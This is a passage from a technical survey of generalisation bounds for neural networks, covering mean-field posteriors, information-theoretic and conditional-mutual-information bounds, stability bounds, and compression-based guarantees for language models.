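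One of the smallest descriptions encodes the adjustment to a model with 8 billion weights in 80 bits, or about 63 nats including the overhead of a code that marks its own length. With 300,567 examples, a penalty of 63 nats adds at most 1.1 percentage points to the training error. With 792 examples, the size of the smallest dataset, it could add 21 points. The pretrained weights add nothing to the penalty, provided that the pretrained model does not depend on the certification data. But the compressed judges' test error on BeaverTails was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than that of judges with the standard adjustments.

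### What a mean-field posterior loses

Pitas concluded that richer posteriors were the most promising way to improve the bounds. A mean-field posterior leaves out correlations between weights, as a problem with two weights shows. Each example x is a pair of numbers from a normal distribution with unknown means. The learner knows that both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9. The weights w estimate the means, and their loss is the log loss, ½(x − w)ᵀΛ(x − w) plus a constant, where Λ is the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. With a flat prior, the exact posterior after n examples is normal, with mean x̄, the average of the data, and covariance Σ/n, so the two weights also have a posterior correlation of 0.9.

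The mean-field posterior has the same mean as the exact posterior, but its variance for each weight is the exact posterior variance of that weight given the other, (1 − 0.9²)/n = 0.19/n. The data determine the difference between the two weights much more precisely than their sum, so the exact posterior is narrow along the difference and wide along the sum. The mean-field posterior has to use the same width in both directions.

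| Direction | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Information, exact sample (nats) | Information, mean-field sample (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 1.9/n | 0.19/n | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| Difference of the weights | 0.1/n | 0.19/n | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Total | | | 0.69 | 1.41 |

These figures hold the true means fixed, so all the information is about random variation in the sample. The information in each direction is ½ ln(1 + r), where r is the variance of x̄ divided by the variance of the learner's noise. The mean-field learner extracts twice as much information because its noise along the sum is too small to mask the sampling variation in x̄.

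The gap, however, is 2/n for both learners. As in the one-parameter problem, it depends only on the covariance of the weights with x̄, which the added noise leaves unchanged because it is independent of the data. Both learners also have the same expected test loss, 2/n above that of the true means. With a posterior correlation of 0.99 the mean-field information rises to 2.51 nats, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The gap stays at 2/n, so the information bound becomes looser even though the predictions get no worse.

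The KL penalty is also higher for the mean-field posterior. The penalty is infinite under a flat prior, but a very broad normal prior makes it finite and barely changes the other figures. With that prior, the mean-field penalty is 0.83 nats higher than the exact posterior's, of which 0.72 nats are additional information and 0.11 are additional divergence between q̄ and the prior.

The loss can be much greater with more weights. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, each with a normal prior of variance 1, and its predictions depend only on their sum divided by √1,000. The data are 1,000 observations of that value, each with independent noise of variance 1. The exact posterior is narrow in one direction and equals the prior in the other 999, so its change in width adds about 3 nats to the KL divergence from the prior. The mean-field posterior has to be narrower than the prior for every weight,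 which adds about 97 nats in total.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) makes the general version of this argument for models that are linear in their weights. If the posterior is normal and includes all the correlations, the number of directions in which its width differs from the prior's is at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs. The corresponding part of the penalty therefore stops growing with the number of weights. For ten-way classification of 50,000 pictures, the limit is still 500,000 directions, but the data may constrain most of them very little, and those add almost nothing to the penalty.

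A full covariance matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries, so people keep only some of the correlations. Pitas kept the correlations among weights entering the same neuron. On MNIST with ten, five and two classes, this improved the bounds by 8.2%, 7.5% and 4.4%, even compared with mean-field bounds whose prior variances he had tuned on the data. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) instead writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and puts the posterior on those. An a-by-b matrix has r(a + b) uncertain numbers instead of ab, where r is the width of the thin matrices. For an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences, the PAC-Bayes bound was informative up to r of about 11. Mean-field posteriors over the full matrices gave vacuous bounds in every configuration.

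### An equality that holds for any learner

For a learner that samples exactly from the Gibbs posterior, the generalisation gap equals (I + L)/γ, where L is the lautum information. With log loss and γ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the exact posterior. In the two-weight problem, I + L is the sum of the ratios r over both directions. This sum is 2 for the exact sample, which gives the correct gap of 2/n. For the mean-field sample it is 10.5, so the formula would give 10.5/n, more than five times the true gap.

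A corrected equality follows from an identity that an earlier section used to show that the Gibbs posterior solves the penalised fit. For any distribution q over weights and any training set S,

γ E_q[L_S(W)] + KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖G_S) − log Z_S,

where G_S is the Gibbs posterior and Z_S its normaliser. Apply this once with q = q̄ and once with q = q_S, and subtract. The normaliser cancels:

γ( E_q̄[L_S(W)] − E_{q_S}[L_S(W)] ) = KL(q̄‖G_S) − KL(q_S‖G_S) + KL(q_S‖p) − KL(q̄‖p).

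Now average over training sets. Weights drawn from q̄ have nothing to do with S, so their average loss on S is the average test error, and the left side becomes γ times the gap. By the identity for the KL penalty, the last two terms on the right become I(S;W). Therefore

gap = (1/γ) [ I(S;W) + E_S KL(q̄‖G_S) − E_S KL(q_S‖G_S) ].

If the learner samples from the Gibbs posterior, q_S equals G_S. The last term is then zero and the middle term is the lautum information, so the old equality is a special case. With log loss and γ = n, the last term is the divergence from the exact posterior, which variational training is designed to minimise.

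The table compares both formulas on the two-weight problem and on the earlier problem of estimating one mean from 100 numbers. In the mean-estimation problem, γ is 100 and one learner uses half the correct posterior variance.

| Learner | I(S;W) | Average KL(q̄‖G_S) | Average KL(q_S‖G_S) | γ × gap by the corrected equality | I + L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, exact posterior | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
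| Two weights, mean-field | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 10.53 |
| One mean, exact posterior | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One mean, half the variance | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

The corrected equality gives the true gap in every row. More exact inference lowers the last divergence, but in these examples the sum of the other two terms falls by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change.

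Perlaza and Zou obtain the same equality by what they call the method of gaps. They start from the left side of the subtraction above, which is the change in training loss when the data stay fixed and the weights come from q̄ instead of q_S. They show that the equality holds for any prior p and any γ for which the terms are finite. The prior need not be a proper distribution, so a flat prior is allowed here. They also rewrite the equality as (I + L)/γ plus a correction that compares the learner with the Gibbs posterior, and they suggest dropping the correction when the learner is close enough to that posterior.

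In the two-weight problem, the mean-field posterior is only 0.83 nats from the exact one, yet the correction is −8.5 against an I + L of 10.5. The correction is this large because the lautum information averages over weights that come from other training sets. Many of these weights lie far into the tails of the mean-field posterior, which is too narrow, and there a modest error in width changes the log density a lot.

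Another of their formulas is easier to interpret. Let U be a second training set from the same source, independent of S. Then

gap = (1/γ) E[ KL(q_S‖G_U) − KL(q_S‖G_S) ].

The gap measures how much closer the learner's posterior is to the Gibbs posterior of its own training set than to that of another training set. For the mean-field learner, the divergence is 0.83 nats for its own training set and 2.83 for the other, and the difference is again 2. Perlaza and Zou say such expressions are meant to aid understanding and don't make the gap easier to compute. For a network, the Gibbs posterior is as intractable as the exact posterior, and computing q̄ would require training on many data sets.

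### Consistency of variational inference

PAC-Bayes bounds compare test error with training error, but statisticians have also asked whether variational posteriors concentrate on the truth as the data grow. Pierre Alquier and James Ridgway gave a general answer in *Concentration of Tempered Posteriors and of their Variational Approximations* (2020). Their theorem covers tempered inference, which raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1, or equivalently multiplies the KL penalty by 1/α.

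Let r(w) be the log-probability of the training set under weights w minus its log-probability under the true source. Let D_α(w) be the Rényi divergence of order α between the model with weights w and the source, for a single example. It is a relative of the KL divergence and is likewise zero only when the two distributions are equal. For fixed w, the average of exp(α·r(w)) over training sets is exactly exp(−n(1 − α)D_α(w)). So exp(α·r(w) + n(1 − α)D_α(w)) has average 1, and the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

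n(1 − α) E[D_α(W)] ≤ E_S[ KL(q_S‖p) − α E_{q_S} r(W) ].

Up to a constant, the expression in brackets on the right is the tempered variational objective, and q_S has the lowest value of it within the family. Replacing q_S with any fixed member q of the family can therefore only increase the right side. This leaves

E[D_α(W)] ≤ min over q of { KL(q‖p) + αn E_q[KL(source‖model)] } / ( n(1 − α) ).

The result doesn't require the family to contain the exact posterior, only some member that lies close to good weights without being too far from the prior. In the one-parameter problem with α = ½ and a true mean of 0, the bound is 0.039 nats and the actual average divergence is 0.0073. In the two-weight problem with a broad prior, restricting q to the mean-field family raises the numerator of the bound by the divergence between the mean-field and exact posteriors, which is 0.83 nats. This amount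 does not grow with n, so at α = ½ the restriction adds 1.66/n to the bound.

For a network the numerator can be very large, because the divergence from the prior generally grows with the number of weights. Badr-Eddine Chérief-Abdellatif addressed this in *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) with a prior under which most weights are exactly zero. He showed that variational inference in such networks keeps the generalisation properties of exact Bayesian inference, and that for smooth target functions it learns at nearly the best rate any method can reach. Choosing the architecture by the variational objective also achieved the optimal rate without overfitting.

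These theorems describe the distribution that minimises the objective, but gradient descent on a network may not find it. They also require a penalty weight above 1, but in practice people often get better results with a weight well below 1, which gives a "cold posterior".

### Stability of variational training

Wei and Khardon (2025), in *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference*, analyse the training run instead of the minimiser. Suppose someone trains on S, then replaces one example z with another, and trains again with the same random choices. The average gap equals the average difference between the second network's loss on z and the first network's loss on z, since only the first one has seen z. If the two posteriors are close, this difference is small. For losses between −1 and 1, they bound the gap by

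2 E[ TV(q_S, q_S′) ],

where S′ is the changed training set and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions can give to any event. (For a loss between 0 and 1 the factor of 2 is unnecessary.) The exact posterior doesn't come into the argument.

For mean-field posteriors, it is then enough to bound how far the means and standard deviations move when one example changes. The two runs take identical steps until z comes up. At that step, their parameters separate by an amount proportional to the learning rate and to the difference between the two examples' gradients. Each later step can multiply the separation by at most a certain factor, the expansion rate. Adding up the contributions gives

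average separation ≤ (1/n) Σ_t (product of the later expansion rates) × (learning rate at step t) × (average gradient difference at step t).

Wei and Khardon cite the factor 1/n in their bound as an advantage over PAC-Bayes bounds, which fall as 1/√n. For the error rate, part of this advantage disappears because their bound contains a term, the square root of the separation between the standard deviations, that falls only as 1/√n. They also divide by the smallest standard deviation they allow, which they fix at 0.01, but the standard deviations in the two-weight problem shrink as 1/√n. Changing one example moves the mean by about 1/n, which is about 1/√n relative to the width of the posterior. A bound of this kind therefore falls as 1/√n, while the true gap falls as 1/n.

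One experiment compared four convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty weight of 0.1. The networks were trained with or without random cropping and flipping of the images, and with either true labels or half of the labels random. The stability bound was informative for every network except the one trained on half-random labels and unaltered images, which overfitted badly. The bound also ranked the four generalisation gaps correctly. The PAC-Bayes bounds were looser in all four cases and did not reflect the benefit of cropping and flipping. The network trained on half-random labels with cropping and flipping had the smallest gap, but it was wrong about half the time on both training and test images.

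The theorem behind these bounds requires an expansion rate that holds for every pair of parameter settings, but Wei and Khardon estimated this rate empirically. They trained two networks from different starting points on the same batches, repeated this ten times, and took the mean plus four standard deviations. This is a reasonable estimate but not a proven limit, so their figures are not guaranteed in the way a PAC-Bayes bound is. The analysis also covers only stochastic gradient descent, and the bound grows with the number of training steps.

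They also used it to compare two training objectives. Ordinary variational training averages the log loss over weights drawn from the posterior. Direct loss minimisation takes the log loss of the averaged predictions. This is closer to how people use a Bayesian network, but it had done worse on neural networks in earlier work, and it generalised worse in their experiment too. The stability analysis gave it a larger bound than ordinary variational training, while the PAC-Bayes bounds for the two were nearly identical. A PAC-Bayes bound depends on the training run only through the final posterior and its training error, so it does not reflect how sensitive the run was to single examples.

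## Point estimates and the problem of infinite information

The guarantees for variational posteriors apply to learners that draw their weights at random, but ordinary training returns one fixed set of weights. If those weights are continuous and the data determine them exactly, I(S;W) is generally infinite. Xu and Raginsky's bound is then infinite too, however small the generalisation gap. Several repairs exist, and they differ in what they measure, what they require and whether the guarantee covers the network people actually use.

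### A tiny gap with infinite information

Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, work through a very simple case. The training set is n points from a normal distribution in d dimensions, with an unknown mean and variance σ² in each coordinate. The learner returns the average of the points, and its loss on a new point is the squared distance between the two. The expected training loss is σ²d(1 − 1/n) and the expected test loss is σ²d(1 + 1/n), so the gap is

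2σ²d/n.

With one dimension, variance 1 and 100 points, the gap is 0.02 and the test loss is 1.01, but the information is infinite, as it was for the posterior mean in the one-parameter problem. Given a training set, P(W|S) puts all its probability on one number, while P(W) is a smooth density that gives any single number probability zero. The KL divergence between them is therefore infinite for every training set.

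If the learner rounds its answer to three decimal places, the answer contains about 6.0 nats of information about the training set, and each further decimal place adds 2.3 nats. The later digits make almost no difference to the predictions, but they keep narrowing down which training set produced the answer.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the information in a real network is finite, but the limit is too high to give a useful bound. At 32 bits each, the weights of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network could hold 36.6 million nats, and the bound on the generalisation gap would be 19.

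A learner can be partly random and still extract infinite information. In another of Bu and colleagues' examples, the data are n points from a standard normal distribution in the plane, and the learner returns the direction of their average. The loss on a new point is minus its distance along that direction. The gap is √(π/(2n)), or 0.125 for 100 points. If the learner instead returns a uniformly random direction 95% of the time, the gap falls to 0.006. The information is still infinite, because the learner returns the exact direction of the average the other 5% of the time.

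### Information about one example at a time

Bu and colleagues' repair starts from the fact that the gap is an average over training examples. For example Zᵢ, the relevant quantity is the expected loss on a fresh example minus the expected loss on Zᵢ, and this depends only on how W and Zᵢ vary together. Applying the proof of Xu and Raginsky's theorem to each example separately gives, for a loss between 0 and 1,

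|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √( I(W;Zᵢ)/2 ).

In the averaging problem, I(W;Zᵢ) is (d/2) ln(n/(n − 1)), which is 0.005 nats for 100 numbers. The other 99 numbers act as noise that hides the remaining one. Someone who already knows those 99 can work out the last number exactly from the average, which is why the total information is infinite. When the examples are independent, the chain rule implies that the separate amounts add up to at most the total, so the new bound is never looser than the old one.

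Squared error is unbounded, and its fluctuations grow as the weight moves away from the data, so the original theorem would not apply even if the information were finite. Bu and colleagues need a condition on the loss only for weights and fresh examples drawn independently of each other. For 100 numbers, their bound is 0.143 and the gap is 0.02. The bound falls only as 1/√n while the gap falls as 1/n, so with 10,000 numbers the bound is about 70 times too large. Wu and colleagues recover the 1/n rate by measuring the excess loss over the best predictor.

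This guarantee applies without any change to the learner's training or weights. However, I(W;Zᵢ) is hard to measure because it requires training on many independent data sets. Bu and colleagues estimated it for a classifier with two weights by training the classifier 5,000 times. The estimated bound shrank at a similar rate to the generalisation gap. Their estimator becomes very inaccurate as the number of weights grows, so this method would not work for a network with a million weights.

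### Noise in training, real or imagined

Another way to make the information finite is to add normal noise to the weights at every training step, as Langevin dynamics does. Suppose the learning rate is η, the noise has variance s² in each weight, and no gradient has norm greater than L. The capacity formula for a noisy channel then shows that one step gives the weights at most (d/2) ln(1 + η²L²/(ds²)) nats about the example it uses, where d is the number of weights. This is at most η²L²/(2s²), which does not depend on d. The total information is at most the sum of these bounds over all steps.

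For each example, Bu and colleagues count only the steps that used it. When the learning rate falls as 1/t with step t and the noise variance equals the learning rate, their bound is of order √(ln K / n) after K passes through the data. An earlier bound, based on the total information, was of order √(ln(nK) / n).

These figures assume much more noise than people normally use. The usual noise variance is 2η/β, with β of the same order as n. Each step can then pass on up to ηL²β/4 nats, which grows in proportion to n, so the bound does not shrink as the data grow, even after dividing by n. With log loss, Langevin dynamics samples from the exact Bayesian posterior when β = n, so the noise that makes inference exact is too weak to make this bound shrink. Stronger noise improves the guarantee, but it can also make training worse, and the guarantee applies only to networks trained with that noise.

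Noise that exists only in the proof avoids this drawback. Stochastic gradient descent runs as usual, and the proof defines a second path that takes the same gradient steps, computed at the real weights, and adds normal noise after each one. The second path therefore always equals the real weights plus the accumulated noise. Its endpoint contains finite information about the data, so Xu and Raginsky's theorem bounds its generalisation gap. The real network's gap can differ from the endpoint's only by the amounts that the training and test losses change when the accumulated noise is added to the final weights, so the guarantee covers the network that training produced.

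The information term depends on how much each batch's gradient differs from the average gradient over the whole source, and on how much that average gradient changes under the noise. More noise reduces this term but increases the change in loss, so the bound is good for a network whose loss hardly changes when its weights move a little. The source is unknown, so we can only estimate the averages needed to calculate the bound.

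*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* allows the noise to depend on earlier steps. Its proof compares each noisy step with a reference step that must not depend on the training set. If the data determine the noise level, the reference step generally has a different noise level, and the bound has to include the KL divergence between the two noise distributions.

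This extra term can be large. If the variance of the noise on one weight is r times the reference variance, the term is ½(r − 1 − ln r) nats per step. A 1% mismatch adds only 0.000025 nats per weight, but that is 25 nats per step for a million weights. Forty such steps would add 1,000 nats, the most that can guarantee a gap of at most 10 points with 50,000 examples. The term disappears if the noise depends only on a fixed schedule or on public data, which is the extra condition under which the paper recovers the simpler bound.

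### Recognising the training examples

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, trace the problem to the data, because a single number from a continuous distribution contains infinite information. A learner that reveals one of its training examples therefore has infinite I(S;W), although revealing one example does not harm generalisation.

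Conditional mutual information, or CMI, measures how well somebody could recognise the training examples by looking at the weights. Suppose we draw 2n examples, arrange them in n pairs, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into the training set. The CMI is the information that the weights give about the n coin tosses to somebody who knows all 2n examples. It cannot exceed the entropy of the tosses, which is n bits (n ln 2 nats), and a learner that reveals one training example has a CMI of one bit. The n unused examples exist only in the definition, so the training procedure doesn't change.

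For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

|gap| ≤ √( 2 CMI / n ).

The gap is the average, over pairs, of the loss on the unused example minus the loss on the training example. If the weights contained no information about the tosses, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, and the average would be zero. The differences lie between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as that of the loss, so the constant is larger than in Xu and Raginsky's theorem.

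CMI works well for a learner whose output depends on only k of its n examples. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the learner's CMI is at most k ln(2n), even if the output reveals those k examples exactly. With k = 100 and n = 50,000, this limit is 1,151 nats and the bound on the gap is 0.21.

For deterministic training of a network, however, the CMI is finite but still useless. Two different halves of the same 2n examples almost always lead to different weights, so the weights identify every coin toss. The CMI is then n ln 2 and the bound is √(2 ln 2) = 1.18. The average of 100 numbers has the same problem, because the 2¹⁰⁰ possible training sets all have different averages and the CMI reaches its maximum of 69 nats. Later versions consider an observer who knows only one pair at a time, so the other examples again hide which member of that pair was used for training. Lu and colleagues include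 these versions in their general framework. They also discuss a design with n + 1 examples, where training leaves out one at random, so an exact calculation needs n + 1 training runs instead of 2ⁿ. In their biased-coin example, this design gives a looser bound.

### Information in the predictions

The weights of a network may identify its training set through details that never affect its output. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, therefore measure how much the network's predictions on a pair of examples reveal about which one was in the training set. For a fixed set of 2n examples, let Fᵢ be the two predictions on pair i and Uᵢ the coin toss for that pair. For a loss between 0 and 1,

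|gap| ≤ average over pairs and example sets of √( 2 I(Fᵢ;Uᵢ) ).

In a two-class problem, Fᵢ is two bits and Uᵢ is one, so the information is easy to estimate from repeated training runs. Fᵢ must include the predictions on both examples, because the predictions on unused examples alone can miss a generalisation gap. For instance, if a learner memorises its training examples and gives the same answer for everything else, it has a gap, but its predictions on unused examples are constant and so contain no information about the tosses.

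The predictions can contain far less information than the weights. Suppose a classifier's only weight is a threshold between two classes, and the learner stores a copy of the training set in the threshold's last digits. Every bound based on the weights is then vacuous. But the predictions on all 2n examples contain at most ln(2en) nats about the tosses, because a threshold can divide the examples in relatively few ways. For n = 50,000, that is 12.5 nats, and the bound on the generalisation gap is 2.2 percentage points.

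Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their bound on networks trained with a fixed random seed, which makes training deterministic. They trained a small convolutional network with about 200,000 weights to tell handwritten fours from nines, and the bound was informative with 75 training examples. Widening the network to about 3 million weights made little difference. They also took an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and continued its training on CIFAR-10. The bound was about three times the generalisation gap at every training set size they tried. With 20,000 examples, the gap was 5 points and the bound was 16.

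Bounds based on the weights would have been infinite or vacuous for these networks, even with a random seed. To compare the two approaches, the researchers trained the same image classifier with Langevin noise. After one pass through 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the generalisation gap was about 0.02, the prediction-based bound was 0.1 and the noise-based bound was 0.45. On the digits, the prediction-based bound was much too large early in training, and the noise-based bound was better for the first 12 passes. The noise-based bound then rose to very high values, while the prediction-based bound followed the gap closely from about the sixteenth pass.

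Using predictions instead of weights does not fully solve the problem when the predictions are continuous. In the averaging problem, the learner's prediction is the average itself, so it identifies the training half just as the weight does. For such cases, Harutyunyan and colleagues add noise to the predictions, in the analysis only, and include the resulting change in loss in the bound. Their bound then depends on how much the prediction on a training example changes when that example is replaced in the training set. For the average of n = 100 numbers with variance 1, and a loss between 0 and 1 whose slope is at most 1, the bound is 0.34, and it falls as 1/√n.

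*A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) keeps even less of the network's output, replacing the two predictions with the two losses. It also replaces the square root with a KL divergence, which gives a much tighter bound when the training error is small. Suppose a network makes no training errors and each pair of losses contains 0.01 nats about its coin toss. The square-root bound on the test error is 14%, the KL version gives 2.0%, and a version that holds only for zero training error gives 1.4%. On the same digits and pictures, the KL version improved significantly on the square-root bound, and it stayed accurate with randomised labels and with changes to the network's width and depth.

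*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (Wang and Mao, 2023) replaces the two losses with their difference. If a network makes no training errors and the loss counts mistakes, the result is exact. Any example the network misclassifies must be the unused one of its pair, so the difference reveals the coin toss, which is ln 2 nats of information. If the network gets both examples right, the difference reveals nothing. The average information per pair is therefore ln 2 times the test error, or 0.099 nats for the CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues, which has a test error of 14.25%.

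A bound this exact only restates the test error, so it cannot explain why the test error is low. The prediction-based bounds have a similar practical limitation. Estimating them requires labelled examples outside the training set, and anyone who has those can measure the test error directly. These bounds are useful for showing which part of a learner's information is responsible for the generalisation gap, but much less useful as guarantees for a network about to be deployed.

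Lu and colleagues (2026) show that the bound never gets looser as the measure moves from predictions to losses, then to differences of losses, and finally to a loss converted into a yes-or-no outcome. The last version is exact. However, a bound based on losses holds only for the measured loss, while one based on the information in the weights holds for any loss. They also extend the prediction-based bounds to designs with any number of unused examples. Liu and colleagues (2026) derive bounds for the 2n-example design from several other measures of divergence. They first bound the difference between the losses on the two halves, then convert this into a bound on the true gap.

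These refinements still don't work for every learner. Wang and Mao acknowledge a convex problem in which the generalisation gap vanishes but their bounds do not. It is also unclear how much information accurate learners must leave in their losses. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* points out that results showing accurate learners must store information in their weights imply nothing about loss differences, which can contain less.

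### Counting the bits of a compressed network

Compression limits the information by replacing the network with a simpler one. If L bits are enough to reconstruct the weights exactly, the weights cannot contain more than L bits about the data. With a prior that favours short descriptions, as in Lamb and colleagues' work on language-model judges, the description length becomes the penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound for a single training set.

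The compression bound needs no extra labelled data, unlike the prediction-based bounds, but it covers only the compressed network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reviews earlier informative bounds, including one for a compressed image classifier trained on more than 1.2 million ImageNet images. It warns that such bounds may not hold for the original networks, and proposes bounds for unmodified networks.

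Language models raise a further difficulty because the words in a document are not independent. Treating each document as one example solves this, but modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that a useful guarantee would then require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely harms its performance. They follow an approach that works with single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model predicts. It keeps the preceding text as it was in the training data and averages the loss over what might have come next. This average is a narrower measure than the loss on new documents.

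Let C be the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and V the number of possible tokens. Leaving out small terms, Finzi and colleagues' bound on the gap is

C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C + the loss added by compression,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The leading term is proportional to C, where earlier token-level bounds had its square root.

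A typical case has 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter after rounding the weights, and 50,000 possible tokens. The bound then adds about 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of around 2. The total is nearly twice the training loss, but it is still informative because guessing at random would give a loss of 10.8 nats. Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Larger models lost less accuracy from rounding and had less variable losses, so their guarantees were tighter.

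*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) gives the strongest current bounds for language models. Rounding a model's weights gives a description of it whose length grows with the number of parameters, however little the model has learned. The paper's method instead describes the training process, using two models called the teacher and the student. The teacher trains on real text in the usual way. Each step of the student's training works as follows.

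1. A random number generator with a known seed produces candidate batches of text from the student's own distribution.
2. A selection rule picks one candidate so that, overall, the chosen batches have the teacher's distribution. The program records only the candidate's number, which takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits.
3. The student trains on the chosen batch.

Anyone with the seed, the student's starting weights and the recorded numbers can repeat its training exactly, so the numbers are a complete description of the final student. If the teacher and student agree, a step adds almost nothing to the length of this description, however unpredictable the text is. Finding the candidates would take far too long in practice, but the bound needs only the description's length, which the program gets by sampling batches directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This takes about 2.3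 times the computation of ordinary training.

With 20 training tokens per parameter, the description took nearly 1 bit per parameter. In the formula above, with 50,000 possible tokens and Σ = 0.1, this gives a gap of at most 0.66 nats. Rounding to 4 bits would raise this bound to 2.1 nats, even if it did no damage to the model. Qiu and colleagues' bounds became tighter as the models grew, because the number of bits per parameter fell.

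Description length also reflects how much a model has learned. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the description grew, and the bound was best after about one pass. They also compared models trained for a single pass on different data sets. Models trained on random or trivially repetitive strings had short descriptions, those trained on images had longer ones, and those trained on text had the longest. The method therefore largely distinguishes learnable structure in the data from randomness, but it also counts information that the student picked up early in training and later lost.

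The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher, and the student has to come from this special training process. One way to extend a guarantee to the original network is to add the difference in loss between it and its simpler replacement. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) proves a bound of this form for a language model, under assumptions about the replacement. The replacement uses only a limited number of internal features. The bound is the sum of its training loss, the measured difference in loss between the two models, an allowance for what the chosen features miss, and a term for the choice of features. Specifying which 1,000 of 100,000 features are used takes at most 5,600 nats, which adds about 0.05 to the bound for a loss between 0 and 1 and a million examples. The difference in loss has to be measured on examples not used to train the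 original model, and those examples could also be used to estimate its test loss directly.

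## Learners that generalise while keeping much information about their data

By Xu and Raginsky's theorem, a learner that keeps little information about its training set has a small average generalisation gap. But a learner that keeps a lot of information can also generalise. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2018) claims that a learner whose information does not grow much more slowly than its data is basically memorising, so its output "is unlikely to generalize to unseen instances". This is not true in general. Some learners keep information that has no effect on their predictions and can be safely deleted. Some tasks, however, force every accurate learner to keep a lot of information, and limiting information in those tasks can make predictions worse.

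### Labels stored in weights that do nothing

Any network that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures can have six hidden units added without changing its predictions. Each picture is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the new units read these numbers directly. They are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which multiply each input by a weight, add up the products and a constant called the bias, and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the weights are between 0 and 1 and the bias is −3,072, the total is never positive, because the products add up to at most 3,072. The new units therefore output zero for every possible picture.

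The six units have 18,432 input weights. Suppose that after training we write the 50,000 training labels into these weights as digits, three to a weight, so that the labels 3, 0 and 7 become the weight 0.307. The new learner has the same training and test error as the old one, and therefore the same gap. But its weights contain at least 166,000 bits about the training set, so the information bound on the gap is at least 107 points, as it was for random labels.

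Conditional mutual information has the same problem, because in nine pairs out of ten the two pictures have different labels and the stored label shows which one was in the training set. Bounds based on predictions are unaffected. Setting the unused weights to zero would also fix the bound. Variational training already discourages storing information in these weights, since moving them away from the prior raises the KL penalty without improving the fit. Limiting information in this way does not change the predictions.

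### Threshold functions

*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which a learner cannot avoid revealing information about its training set. N points lie in a row with an unknown cut. Points before the cut have label 0 and the rest have label 1. The learner sees n labelled points and must return a cut that agrees with all of them. The paper proves that for every such learner, random or not, there is a data source for which the returned cut reveals at least of order (log log N)/n² bits about the training set.

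For a deterministic learner, the proof reduces to a fact about tables. Let N = 2^k. Suppose the training set contains one point j with label 1, and every other example is the same earlier point i with label 0. The learner must put the cut between i and j. Its answers form a symmetric N-by-N table, with the answer for i and j in row i, column j, and i itself in the diagonal cell of row i. Every entry then lies between its row number and its column number, and any such table has a row with at least k + 1 different entries.

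The proof is by induction. A two-by-two table has such a row. If every table of one size has a row with k + 1 different entries, then in a table twice as wide and tall, the top left quarter has a row r with k + 1 different entries, all from the first half of the points. The bottom right quarter has a column c with k + 1 different entries, all from the second half. If the entry where r and c cross is from the first half, it is new to column c. If it is from the second half, it is new to row r. Either r or c therefore has at least k + 2 different entries in the full table. The table is symmetric, so if c is the one with k + 2, the matching row has them too.

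The bad source puts most of its probability on the first point, a little on point r, and a little on the points that produce different answers when paired with r. When r and one of these other points each turn up once, the learner's answer reveals which point it was, and this gives about log k bits of information. Bassily and colleagues counted only training sets in which the two points come last, which happens with probability of order 1/n². Nachum and colleagues removed this factor by noting that shuffling the examples before training cannot increase the information, so it is enough to consider learners that ignore the order. The two points may then appear anywhere in the training set, and such sets occur about 9% of the time however large n is. Nachum and colleagues also showed that the information adds up when a learner has to find d separate cuts.

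These amounts are small in practice. If the points are all the 64-bit numbers, log log N is 6 bits. Bassily and colleagues show that choosing at random among the cuts that fit the data reveals at most one bit more than that. With 7 bits, 1,000 examples and no training errors, the fast-rate bound limits the expected test error to 0.5%. On a continuous line the information is unbounded, although the task is no harder. Roi Livni and Shay Moran extended this to learners that may return something other than a cut, as Livni reports in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023).

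The difficulty comes from numerical precision and from not knowing how the inputs are distributed. A learner that knows their distribution can prepare a list of well-spaced thresholds in advance and return the first that fits its data. Such a learner keeps information of order log n about the data, whatever N is. Steinke and Zakynthinou also give a threshold learner whose conditional mutual information is at most 2, even for continuous data.

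### A million coordinates and a tiny gap

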